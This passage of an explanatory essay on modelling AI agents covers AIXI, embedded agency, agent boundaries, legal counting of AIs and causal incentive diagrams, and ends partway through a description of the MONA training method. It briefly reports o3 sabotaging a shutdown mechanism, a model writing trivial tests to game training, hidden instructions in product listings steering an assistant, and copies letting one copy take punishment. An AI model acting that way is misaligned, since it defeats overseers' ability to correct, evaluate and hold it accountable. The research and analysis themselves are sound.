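# Modelling AI agents within networks of users, tools and other agents

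## What does the model of a self-contained agent assume?

In both artificial intelligence and economics, an agent is a system that takes in information and chooses actions. Thermostats, chess programs, shoppers, and the language-model assistants that now book travel and write software are all agents. To predict what an agent will do, theorists usually begin with an idealised one that has a definite boundary between itself and the world, has a single goal, and picks whatever action best serves that goal given what it knows. This self-contained agent is the usual starting point in agent foundations, the field that tries to state mathematically what it means to pursue a goal.

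AI agents in use rarely look like this. They take instructions from several people, act through tools that other companies run, and negotiate with other agents, some of which run the same underlying model. An agent's network consists of the users, tools and other agents that it affects or that affect it, and the channels between them. The idealised model's predictions may hold within a network or fail badly, depending on which assumptions they rely on. Most of those assumptions are easy to miss because they are built into the notation.

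### The loop and the formula

Russell and Subramanian give a clean version of that notation in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. An agent is a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action. The environment has a state and two rules. One rule takes the current state and the agent's action and gives the next state, and the other determines what the agent perceives of the state. After each action, the state changes and the agent adds a new percept to its history before acting again. The definition doesn't require the agent to think, so a lookup table would qualify.

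Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, uses the same loop, with probabilities added. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) writes the agent's policy as $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of action $a$ after history $h$. The environment is $\nu(e \mid h, a)$, the probability of percept $e$ after the agent takes action $a$ following history $h$. Each percept contains an observation and a reward.

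The loop says nothing about which action the agent will choose. For that the standard model adds a utility function $U$, which puts a number on how good each outcome is. An expected utility maximiser then takes the action with the highest probability-weighted value:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid h, a)\, U(o)$$

Here $o$ runs over the possible outcomes and $P$ is the agent's own probability, which may be wrong. Suppose a shopping program can order from a seller who delivers nine times in ten, for a gain of £200 if the parcel arrives and a loss of £100 if it doesn't. The order is worth $0.9 \times 200 - 0.1 \times 100 = 170$, which is more than a certain gain of £150. If the program estimated that the seller delivered only eight times in ten, it would value the order at £140 and choose the certain £150.

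John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that any agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome. Two of the axioms are completeness, which means that the agent can compare any two options, and transitivity, which means that its preferences never run in a circle. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) points out that without these two axioms, preferences don't support the choice of a most preferred outcome. The theorem assumes one agent with one set of preferences, and much of that assumption is in doubt in a network.

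AIXI is what this recipe becomes when computing power has no limit. The agent starts out considering every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that simple worlds count for more. As percepts arrive, it discards the programs that would have produced different ones. It then looks ahead through all the futures that the surviving programs allow, to the end of its life, and takes the first step of the best plan. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole agent, which he had devised in 2000, into a line. It is easier to read as two:

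$$a_k^* = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} W(a_{1:m}, e_{1:m})\,(r_k + \dots + r_m)$$

$$W(a_{1:m}, e_{1:m}) = \sum_{q \,:\, T(q,\, a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $e_k$ is the percept in cycle $k$, $r_k$ is the reward it contains, and $m$ is the last cycle. The sequences $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ contain all the actions and percepts from cycle 1 to cycle $m$. $T$ is a universal computer that runs program $q$ on the agent's actions, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. The alternating maxima and sums represent the planning, and $W$ is the total weight of the programs that output those percepts when given those actions.

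*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that other agents can outperform AIXI in particular environments, but none can beat its average performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, but approximations exist, and Hutter reports one that learned to play Pac-Man, noughts and crosses and a miniature form of poker without being given the rules.

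### Two meanings of "bounded"

People who argue that real agents are nothing like AIXI often say that real agents are "bounded", which can refer to two separate objections.

Critics most often object to the model's assumptions about resources. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, pointed out that real decision-makers have little time and limited ability to deliberate, so they search until they find something good enough. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this idea to current AI agents and suggests judging a decision by the information, time and resources available when the agent made it. Russell and Subramanian wanted a stricter standard than "good enough". They give the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but takes $10^{50}$ times too long. Instead of the best action, they propose looking for the program that performs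 best on a given machine in a given environment, with the time it spends thinking counted against it.

The other complaint concerns the sharp boundary between agent and world. Having a boundary is different from being bounded, which means having limited computation and information. AIXI has a boundary but no limits on computation. Russell and Subramanian's agents have tight limits and an equally sharp boundary, since the agent function and the environment remain separate objects that exchange only percepts and actions.

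*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models an agent as a process that the environment simulates within a finite portion of its own state. Such an environment necessarily has more capacity than any agent within it, so an agent that is part of its world always has limits. But an agent can have limits without being part of its world. In practice, faster hardware eases a deployed agent's resource limits, but it won't create a missing boundary between the agent and its environment.

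### Five assumptions in the notation

A program that plays solitaire satisfies all of the following. An agent in a network may satisfy none of them.

- The boundary comes with the problem. Whoever writes down the sets of actions and percepts has already decided what is agent and what is world. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which introduced AIXI, agent and environment are two machines joined by two tapes, and each machine reads what the other writes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, spell out a less obvious part of this: percepts may change what AIXI does next, but no event in the environment can overwrite its policy.
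- There is one goal, and it stays put. The reward or the utility function enters the formula once and never changes. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the idea that maximising one signal can capture every goal among their field's dogmas. They would keep it only in a more nuanced form.
- The environment doesn't model the agent. In $\nu(e \mid h, a)$ the response depends on what the agent has done and is doing. The policy $\pi$ isn't among the inputs, so the function has no place for a seller who reads the buyer's source code and prices accordingly.
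- Other agents are fixed parts of the world. Meulemans and colleagues show how to combine a many-agent world with everyone else's policies into a "personal environment" for the agent that remains. This is mathematically exact, and it even lets the others learn, because a policy can depend on the whole history. What stays fixed is their rule for learning and responding. If they would pick a different rule on finding out which policy this agent has, then the best policy for the old personal environment may be a poor one in the new.
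- Results hold for one agent at a time. AIXI's optimality theorem compares candidates for a single seat and is silent on what happens when AIXI fills several. In 2012 Hutter still listed how AIXI would deal with another AIXI among the largely unexplored questions. The obstacle is that AIXI only considers computable environments, and an environment with a second AIXI in it isn't one.

Abel and colleagues also complain that reinforcement learning concentrates on modelling environments and neglects agents. This may partly explain why several of these assumptions received little scrutiny for so long.

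### When the agent is inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known survey of the problems that arise when no boundary separates an agent from its environment. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, which may also contain other agents that model it. The survey contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold the entire game in his head, and never needs to think about himself. AIXI is a theory of this kind of agent. Emmy lives inside her game, with no screen or controller. She is smaller than the world she must understand, can alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

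Demski and Garrabrant accept that an idealisation can be useful even if it can't run on a real machine, as frictionless planes are in physics, but they reject this as a defence of AIXI. AIXI succeeds because the true world is among its hypotheses and because the agent is bigger than anything it has to learn about. Emmy can't approximate that in any straightforward way, and some of her problems never arise for Alexei. The survey sorts her problems into four areas. For modelling networks, it matters which of these areas require a second agent.

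The area they call decision theory concerns what it means to choose when the choice is itself a fact about the world. Part of the problem arises even when the agent is alone. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and searches for proofs about what it would get from each. If it finds a proof that taking the five pays more, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time, this agent takes the five. If it had proved that taking the ten yields nothing, it would take the five. "The agent takes the ten" would then be false, and a false premise implies anything, including that the ten yields nothing. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, turns this circular reasoning into a valid proof, which the agent finds. The other part of the area concerns what an agent should do when its surroundings contain a copy of it, or something that can predict it.

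Embedded world-models, the second area, is about representing a world that is too big for the agent to hold in full. Most of the difficulties also arise for a solitary agent, which can't model itself in full detail or work out everything that follows from its beliefs. Other agents make one difficulty much worse. Standard learning guarantees need a grain of truth, which means that the agent gives the real world, including any other agents in it, a non-zero prior probability. This assumption may be unrealistic for a lone learner, though it is usually consistent, but with several learners it may be contradictory. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each try to win and each predict the other better than chance, the predictions can't both come true, and if each tries to simulate the other in full, neither simulation ever finishes.

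Robust delegation concerns handing a goal to something more capable, as when an employer delegates to an agent or a person to an AI system. The survey also applies it to a single agent over time, on the grounds that an embedded agent's future self is, to that agent, another part of the environment. Subsystem alignment, the last area, concerns an agent's own parts working at cross purposes. For example, an agent that builds houses might start a sub-agent that cares only about stairs. There are then two agents with different goals, which can be studied with the same tools as any other pair of agents. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating embeddedness as a set of separate difficulties, and problems within one agent can't be cleanly separated from problems between several either.

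Giving up assumptions can also make a model less useful. Wyeth and Hutter discuss an earlier proposal by Orseau and Ring which, in its most extreme version, treats the agent as just some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. They concede that this seems to cover every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. For prediction, it usually makes more sense to relax only the assumption that a given case violates.

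### A purchasing assistant among other agents

An invented case shows all five assumptions failing at once. A user asks an AI assistant to buy a refurbished laptop for less than £600. The assistant is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it memory, tools and a loop of repeated calls. A company, the operator, runs the shopping service and has given the assistant standing instructions. The user and the operator are both principals, people or organisations on whose behalf the agent acts. The assistant finds laptops through a search tool and pays through a payment tool, each run by a different firm. The seller also has an agent, which haggles with the assistant. Another copy of the assistant's model is acting for a rival buyer who wants a laptop from the same stock.

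The boundary between the assistant and its surroundings is unclear, since the scaffold's memory file could count as part of either. Text from a product listing also reaches the model through the same input as the user's request, so instructions hidden in a listing could change how the assistant behaves, whereas nothing in AIXI's world can change AIXI's policy. The assistant also has more than one goal to serve, because the user wants the cheapest decent machine and the operator has told the assistant to favour partner shops.

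The seller's agent has dealt with this model thousands of times and can estimate the most the assistant would pay. Its asking price therefore depends on the assistant's policy as well as on what the assistant has said today. An operator might tune the assistant to haggle harder and find that it saves £40 a purchase when tested on last month's negotiations. That figure assumes that the seller's agent will behave as before. If the seller responds by opening £40 higher, most of the gain may disappear. Even if the new policy is the best one for a single buyer facing this seller, it may not be the best when two copies of the assistant bid for the same stock.

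### Games and interventions

Game theory starts from the last of these difficulties. An agent's best response is a strategy that maximizes its expected utility, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random with equal probability.

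The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of how an equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than they need be. Suppose the seller has one good laptop and one worn one. At the low price, either buyer would gain £50 from the good one or £10 from the worn one. The assistant and the rival's copy can each hold at the low price or raise their offer by £10. The higher bidder gets the good laptop, and a coin toss decides if the offers match. Each cell gives the assistant's expected gain in pounds, then the copy's.

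| | Copy holds | Copy raises |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant holds | 30, 30 | 10, 40 |
| Assistant raises | 40, 10 | 20, 20 |

The assistant and the copy each gain £10 by raising, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to raise. Each then gets £20, when both could have had £30. If they play a known number of rounds and have unlimited computing power, defection (here, raising) remains the only equilibrium strategy. Limited computing power can make cooperation possible. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. So limits on an agent's computation can have different effects when it interacts with other agents than when it acts alone.

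Game theory drops only some of these assumptions. Each player still has a given boundary and a fixed utility function, and the equilibrium concept assumes that players have a correct picture of one another without explaining how they could have learned it. Demski and Garrabrant think that dividing the world into agents and everything else is almost as bad as the dualism they object to in AIXI. That seems harsh, since game theory at least lets the other agents respond, but the objection matters whenever the players are copies or can read each other's code.

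The other tool is the causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Suppose strong demand for a laptop raises the asking price and slows delivery, and the assistant offers more when the asking price is higher. The arrows run from demand to price, from demand to delivery time, and from price to offer, so high offers go with late deliveries in the sales records. An intervention sets a variable from outside and deletes the arrows into it, leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. Setting the offer to £600, written $do(\text{offer} = 600)$, has no effect on delivery, so $P(\text{late} \mid \text{offer} = 600)$ is higher than $P(\text{late} \mid do(\text{offer} = 600))$, and treating the two as equal would mistake a correlation for an effect of the offer.

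In the bidding game, the assistant and the rival's copy run the same model, which is a common cause of their offers. Seeing the assistant raise its offer is therefore evidence that the copy will raise too. If an intervention sets the assistant's offer instead, the model no longer influences that offer, and the forecast for the copy doesn't change. Meulemans and colleagues describe both calculations as ways for an agent to use predictions to make a choice, and against a copy the two can recommend opposite bids.

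## Where does an AI agent end and its surroundings begin?

Before anyone can draw a causal graph of the laptop purchase, they have to decide which parts of it are the assistant. The language model presumably is. The memory file might be, since the assistant wrote it and relies on it. One could even argue for including the company that trained the model and will retrain it if customers complain. Some researchers have tried to define what counts as a boundary between inside and outside. Others start from behaviour and ask how a system would react if its actions began to have different effects. These approaches can lead to different boundaries for the same AI system, which matters to anyone who wants to predict what it will do or hold someone responsible for it.

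### Drawing the line

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that stands between the inside of a system and the outside. If $I$ is the inside, $O$ the outside and $B$ the blanket, then

$$P(I, O \mid B) = P(I \mid B)\, P(O \mid B)$$

Someone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. This idea is central to active inference, a theory in which agents act to make what they perceive less surprising. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) applies the theory to people using computers, and divides the blanket into states that sense the environment and states that act on it. For the purchasing assistant, a natural blanket is all the text entering or leaving the model.

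The boundary can be drawn in different places, though. Murray-Smith and colleagues first model a user and a computer as two agents, each part of the other's environment. They then add an interface agent between the two, whose environment consists of both the user and the computer. The boundary can also move in the laptop case. If the inside is the model alone, the blanket includes whatever the model reads from and writes to its memory file. Counting the file as part of the inside shrinks the blanket to the messages exchanged with people and tools. The equation holds in both cases, provided nobody else edits the file.

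A less obvious problem is that the assistant and the rival buyer's copy share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Even after reading every message the assistant sent or received, an observer who doesn't know the weights would learn something about the copy's inner workings by inspecting the assistant's. So the equation fails unless the blanket also includes the weights, which are neither sensory nor active states.

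Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, finds this line of work promising but hard to apply beyond the simplest agents and environments. A blanket alone also doesn't make something an agent. A rock's surface separates its interior from the weather in much the same way, so Murray-Smith and colleagues require an agent to perceive and act with a purpose.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2021) offers an alternative that does not use sensing and acting states. A Cartesian frame is a triple $C = (A, E, \cdot)$, where $A$ is the set of options for the agent, $E$ is the set of options for the environment, and $a \cdot e$ is the possible world that results when the agent takes $a$ and the environment takes $e$. It can be written as a matrix with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. Suppose the memory file records the user's spending limit, and the model can either offer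 that amount or ignore the file and offer £550.

| | File says £500 | File says £600 |
|---|---|---|
| Model follows the file | offer of £500 | offer of £600 |
| Model ignores the file | offer of £550 | offer of £550 |

Each cell stands for a whole world, including the file's contents. The offer in the first row varies by column, so the frame can represent an agent that responds to its surroundings without a separate channel for observations.

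Now move the file inside the agent. The same four worlds become four rows in a single column, because the agent settles both the file and the offer, and in this tiny example that leaves the environment nothing to decide. Garrabrant's framework has a way to compare the two frames, called a morphism. A morphism from $(A, E, \cdot)$ to $(B, F, \star)$ consists of a function $g$ that turns each of the first agent's options into one of the second's, and a function $h$ that turns each state of the second environment into one of the first, such that

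$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$$

for every $a$ in $A$ and $f$ in $F$. Here there is a morphism from the model-only frame to the model-plus-file frame, and none in the other direction. The larger agent can make sure that the file says £500, whereas no row of the table above can.

This lets modellers state exactly what an agent gains or loses when they redraw its boundary. It doesn't help them choose the boundary, because the definition accepts any division of the world into rows and columns, including one that gives a rock a single row. The frame also contains no goals.

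### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A profit-maximising firm qualifies because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. An earlier proposal counted a system as an agent if citing a goal gave a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this test depends only on what the system actually does, and may therefore count the rock as an agent.

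To make the test precise, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the causal graph. In an ordinary graph, the rule for how a variable depends on its causes is hidden in an equation. The second layer represents each variable's rule with a separate "mechanism variable". An experimenter can then change one rule and see which others change in response.

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse aims right, it finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and if it aims left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the cheese's mechanism so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse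 that knows about the change aims left. The mouse's decision rule has responded to the change in the cheese's mechanism, so an arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism variable to the decision's.

Changing the mechanism means changing it for every run, so that the mouse has a chance to find out. If the experimenter moves the cheese on only one run, after the mouse has learned to go right, the mouse still goes right.

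If a mouse knows the floor has become so slippery that it will go the wrong way three times in four, it will also change its aim, though it presumably doesn't care about the ice itself. Kenton and colleagues separate means from ends by cutting links in the causal model. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so its position was only a means. The cheese is a goal because the mouse's response to it doesn't depend on anything further downstream. To count as a decision, the mouse's choice must also stop responding once it has no effect on anything. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change.

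The procedure can fail when the system contains several agents. If a human and a robot share one goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It also misses an agent whose choice affects its own payoff only through another agent's reaction. Kenton and colleagues report both failures themselves, and both situations seem likely to be common in networks.

### One new fee, four verdicts

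A hypothetical change to the laptop case shows how much the answer depends on what one tests. The payment tool's "reserve" command used to hold a laptop for a day for free, but the firm that runs the tool now charges £15 each time. Nobody tells the assistant, and the fee appears only on the receipt.

| System tested | Likely response to the fee | What the response would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model without memory | Goes on reserving | Nothing, as there is no response |
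| Model with scaffold and memory | Stops once the file contains a few receipts | The user's request for a cheap laptop |
| Training process | Produces a model that reserves less, if the training tasks include the fee and the reward counts it | The reward |
| Company that retrains the model | Retrains, rewrites the instructions or drops the tool, if the fee hurts its business | Revenue and reputation |

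The first system fails the test and the others can pass it, with three different goals. Kenton and colleagues reach similar conclusions about simpler machines. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat connected to it carries on as before, so it isn't an agent. Designers who knew about the swap would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy doesn't change when its actions start to have different effects. They take this to show that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

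Language models complicate this because they can read. If the prompt mentions the £15 fee, even the frozen model will probably stop reserving. Kenton and colleagues are confident that humans are agents partly because it is easy to tell a human, in ordinary language, that an action now has different consequences. Whether the frozen model qualifies on the same grounds depends on the graph. If the prompt is one of the variables, the model has applied the same rule to a different input, so it does not qualify. If the graph leaves out the prompt and shows only the decision to reserve, the rule for that decision has changed, so the model counts as an agent.

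An operator can just as easily turn the assistant in the table's second row back into the first system by wiping the memory file after every purchase, without changing the model or the tools.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this dependence with a thermometer. The variables are a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is classed as the decision and a correct reading as the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer itself a decision aimed at correct readings. Leaving out only correctness makes the designer appear to want a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake.

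### What someone has to choose first

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this point to agency in general. They divide a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and others into four properties, and argue that establishing any of them requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call a set of four such choices a reference frame.

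- Individuality means having a boundary that separates the system from its surroundings. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on the activity. A learning program built on a neural network raises the same issue, since the agent could be the whole network and its random number generator or just the last few layers. The choice has mathematical consequences, because the optimal policy can differ from one boundary to another.
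- The system must be the source of its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its fall, while a bird is the source of its wingbeats. Here Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, whose test can find an agent with one choice of variables and no agent with another.
- Normativity means having goals. The trouble is that any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to want exactly that. A reward of zero for everything also fits any behaviour whatsoever, since it makes all actions equally good. To rule out such goals an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
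- Adaptivity means that inputs affect outputs in a way that counts as adjustment. A policy that gives different actions for different inputs looks adaptive if any change in output counts. It looks fixed if one notices that the same input always produces the same action.

The last of these generalizes the puzzle of the frozen language model. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They give no proof and no mathematical definition of a reference frame, and they leave open how to choose one.

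The first two of the four arguments seem hard to reject, because in both cases a definite calculation gives a different result when the boundary or the variables change. The argument about goals proves less, because it shows only that watching a system can't establish its goal. Abel and colleagues note that the research they cite on this concerns behaviour observed without intervention. Intervening rules out many of the implausible candidate goals. For example, the broken thermostat's output stays the same if someone swaps the heater for a cooler or moves the thermostat to a different climate, so "it wants 20 degrees" predicts nothing more than "it always outputs 20".

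### Counting agents in order to hold them liable

Courts can't leave the boundary of an AI agent undefined for long. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets its AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with many small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because an AI routed the household's traffic through a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, none of the surviving systems accepts responsibility, and it isn't clear how many AI actors there were.

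Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identification. Thin identification ties each action to a human principal. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the unit that misbehaved and give it a reason to stop. They want thick identification because owners often can't foresee or monitor what their agents do, just as an employer can't prevent every crime by an employee.

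An agent's boundary should follow its goals, however many bodies are involved, as an example with twins named Anna and Betty illustrates. In one version, Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does wrong, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna. Punishing Anna then has no effect on Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. In the other version, each twin is content as long as one of them gets what they want. Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law must treat the pair as one agent and punish both.

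That rule is hard to apply to AI systems. Copies of a model may share one goal or each have their own, and models from different companies can work as a team. One long-running assistant may have its weights, instructions and memory gradually replaced, while other instances exist for only a few seconds. A copy may include only the weights, or an entire conversation as well. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights, and two instances can behave alike for different reasons.

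Arbel and colleagues cite some evidence on whether models treat their copies as themselves. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Among models that already resisted, resistance became more common when the prompt added that the machine held the only copy and that the model would never run again. Arbel and colleagues say this suggests that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That seems a lot to infer from one added sentence, especially since the sentence also makes the shutdown sound more final.

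Arbel and colleagues can't find a natural boundary, so they propose creating a legal one. An "A-corp" would be a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property and be sued, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate, so that every official act could be traced to named owners. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with others that want the same things. Badly organised A-corps would lose their assets and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents, though when a group counts as a single agent is a separate question. A-corps don't exist yet, so this is a forecast. It also depends on AI managers being able to tell which other AIs share their goals, which is close to the problem of finding a boundary that humans couldn't solve.

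Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, reject the search for a unit that possesses agency. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another, and to machines, in particular social and legal situations. Observers can differ in this, and in one study they cite, some people who talked to a chatbot saw it as an agent and others didn't. They therefore consider claims that AI has "increasing agency" to be nonsense, though convenient for companies because the claims can shift blame from the developer to an opaque neural network. They would rather ask how people come to treat a system as accountable, a process known as the social licensing of agency.

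The warning about blame applies to thick identification, because a developer could point to the A-corp as the wrongdoer. Requiring identifiable human owners solves this only in part, as the owner and the developer may be different people. However, the sociological account doesn't fully explain what AI systems do. Whether an assistant with a memory file stops reserving laptops doesn't depend on what its customers believe about its agency. Those beliefs affect the customers, who may supervise the assistant less closely or complain to a different company. Timaite and Castelle's account is therefore strongest when used to predict how people behave.

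### Is the choice of frame arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary, which leaves them open to an objection. If agency depends on a frame and anyone may pick any frame, then the statement "the assistant is trying to save the user money" might describe only the speaker's preferences.

Their arguments support only the weaker claim that more than one frame is possible. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but it can be measured once the frame is chosen. Similarly, once a modeller has fixed the variables, the causal test has an answer that experiments can contradict. The three thermometer diagrams don't contradict one another because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, the thermometer's mechanism variable means different things in different diagrams. It is the relation between blueprint and thermometer when the blueprint is included, and the probability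 of each kind of thermometer when it isn't. Physics has the advantage of exact rules for converting speeds between frames. Garrabrant's morphisms may be a start on such rules for agents, but they cover only options and outcomes, not goals or adaptation.

A better reply is that frames can be wrong. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible standard for choosing between them, and Kenton and colleagues give an example where it matters. In a common reinforcement learning design called actor-critic, one component (the actor) chooses actions using feedback from another (the critic), which tries to predict the reward. A modeller might reasonably treat only the critic as an agent, but the resulting diagram would falsely imply that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. A diagram with two agents describes the system correctly. So does a coarser one that treats the whole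 system as a single agent, which also shows the attempt to influence the reward. The choice of frame therefore seems not to be arbitrary, though there may be no single right answer, since two frames succeed at different levels of detail.

The £15 fee works in much the same way. Someone who treats the frozen model as the whole system will correctly predict that reservations continue on the first day, but would get the following year wrong. The better unit for the following month is the model with its memory file, and for the year it is probably the company. The observer still chooses which interventions to ask about and how far ahead to look, so a regulator who cares about fines may need a different boundary from an engineer who cares about fees.

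A boundary that predicts a system's behaviour well may stop doing so once it is used to assign punishment, if the system can react to it. Suppose a regulator finds that each copy of a model behaves like a separate agent, and decides to penalise copies individually. If the copies share a goal, they now have a reason to let one disposable copy take the punishment for what the others do, as Anna did for Betty.

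## How do an agent's incentives change when others respond to what it does?

After deciding where the purchasing assistant ends and its surroundings begin, a modeller must work out which parts of those surroundings the assistant has reason to influence and which it has reason to find out about. The modeller can largely do this with a causal graph if the assistant is the only agent and its environment follows fixed rules. The graph is much less reliable if the surroundings include a seller who draws conclusions from what the assistant does. Knowing something useful can then even leave the assistant worse off.

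### One agent, one decision

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with one agent's decisions and utilities marked on it. It has no loops, and no arrows lead out of a utility. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and cares only about the students' test results. The decision affects attendance, which affects results. Illness and the number of graduate students in the class also affect attendance. The lecturer has also just read the reviews of a recent paper. In this example, the lecturer has a reason to influence only attendance and results. Healthier students would help, but putting the lecture online doesn't affect their health, and the reviews don't affect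 the results.

*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, calls such a reason an instrumental control incentive. Carey and colleagues had earlier given essentially the same definition under a shorter name. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some situation $\mathrm{pa}_D$ that the agent might face and some alternative decision $d$ such that

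$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\,]$$

The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its actual decision. On the left, $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$, while the actual decision still determined everything else. If the lecture takes place in the hall, for example, the left-hand side is the expected result of a lecture in the hall with the attendance an online lecture would have had. If the two sides differ, some of the decision's effect on results comes through changes in attendance.

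When a graph has a single decision, an instrumental control incentive on $X$ is possible if and only if the arrows lead from the decision to $X$ and on from $X$ to a utility. The path to $X$ gives the agent the means to influence $X$, and the path from $X$ to a utility gives it the motive. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who would like to control the weather for the sake of his grass but whose decision doesn't affect the weather. An earlier definition required only the path from $X$ to a utility. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

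A path means only that an incentive is possible, because some set of numbers would produce one but the actual numbers may not. Without a path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. It is therefore better at ruling incentives out than at predicting what an agent will do.

The value of information measures how much an agent gains from observing a variable before it decides:

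$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi^{+}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \max_{\pi \in \Pi^{-}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$$

Policies in $\Pi^{+}$ may depend on $X$, while those in $\Pi^{-}$ may not. The shopping program could place an order worth £170 on average or accept a guaranteed £150. If it knew in advance whether the parcel would arrive, it would order in the nine cases out of ten when it would, gaining £200, and take the £150 otherwise. Its average gain would be $0.9 \times 200 + 0.1 \times 150 = 195$, compared with £170 without the information, so the information is worth £25. There is a graphical test for this too. Roughly, $X$ can be worth observing only if it gives information about a utility that the decision affects, beyond what the agent's other observations already provide. *Agent Incentives* proves that this well-known test is complete: whenever a graph passes it, some set of numbers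 makes the observation valuable.

For a lone agent the value of information can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore what it has learned.

### Removing an incentive through training

The path test has a practical use in reinforcement learning, where an agent may learn to do something early that makes later rewards easy to collect. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tests for a program and then the program. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass.

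Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent on one step at a time. An overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be later on, without seeing what it actually leads to, and this approval counts as part of the reward:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\left( r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \right)$$

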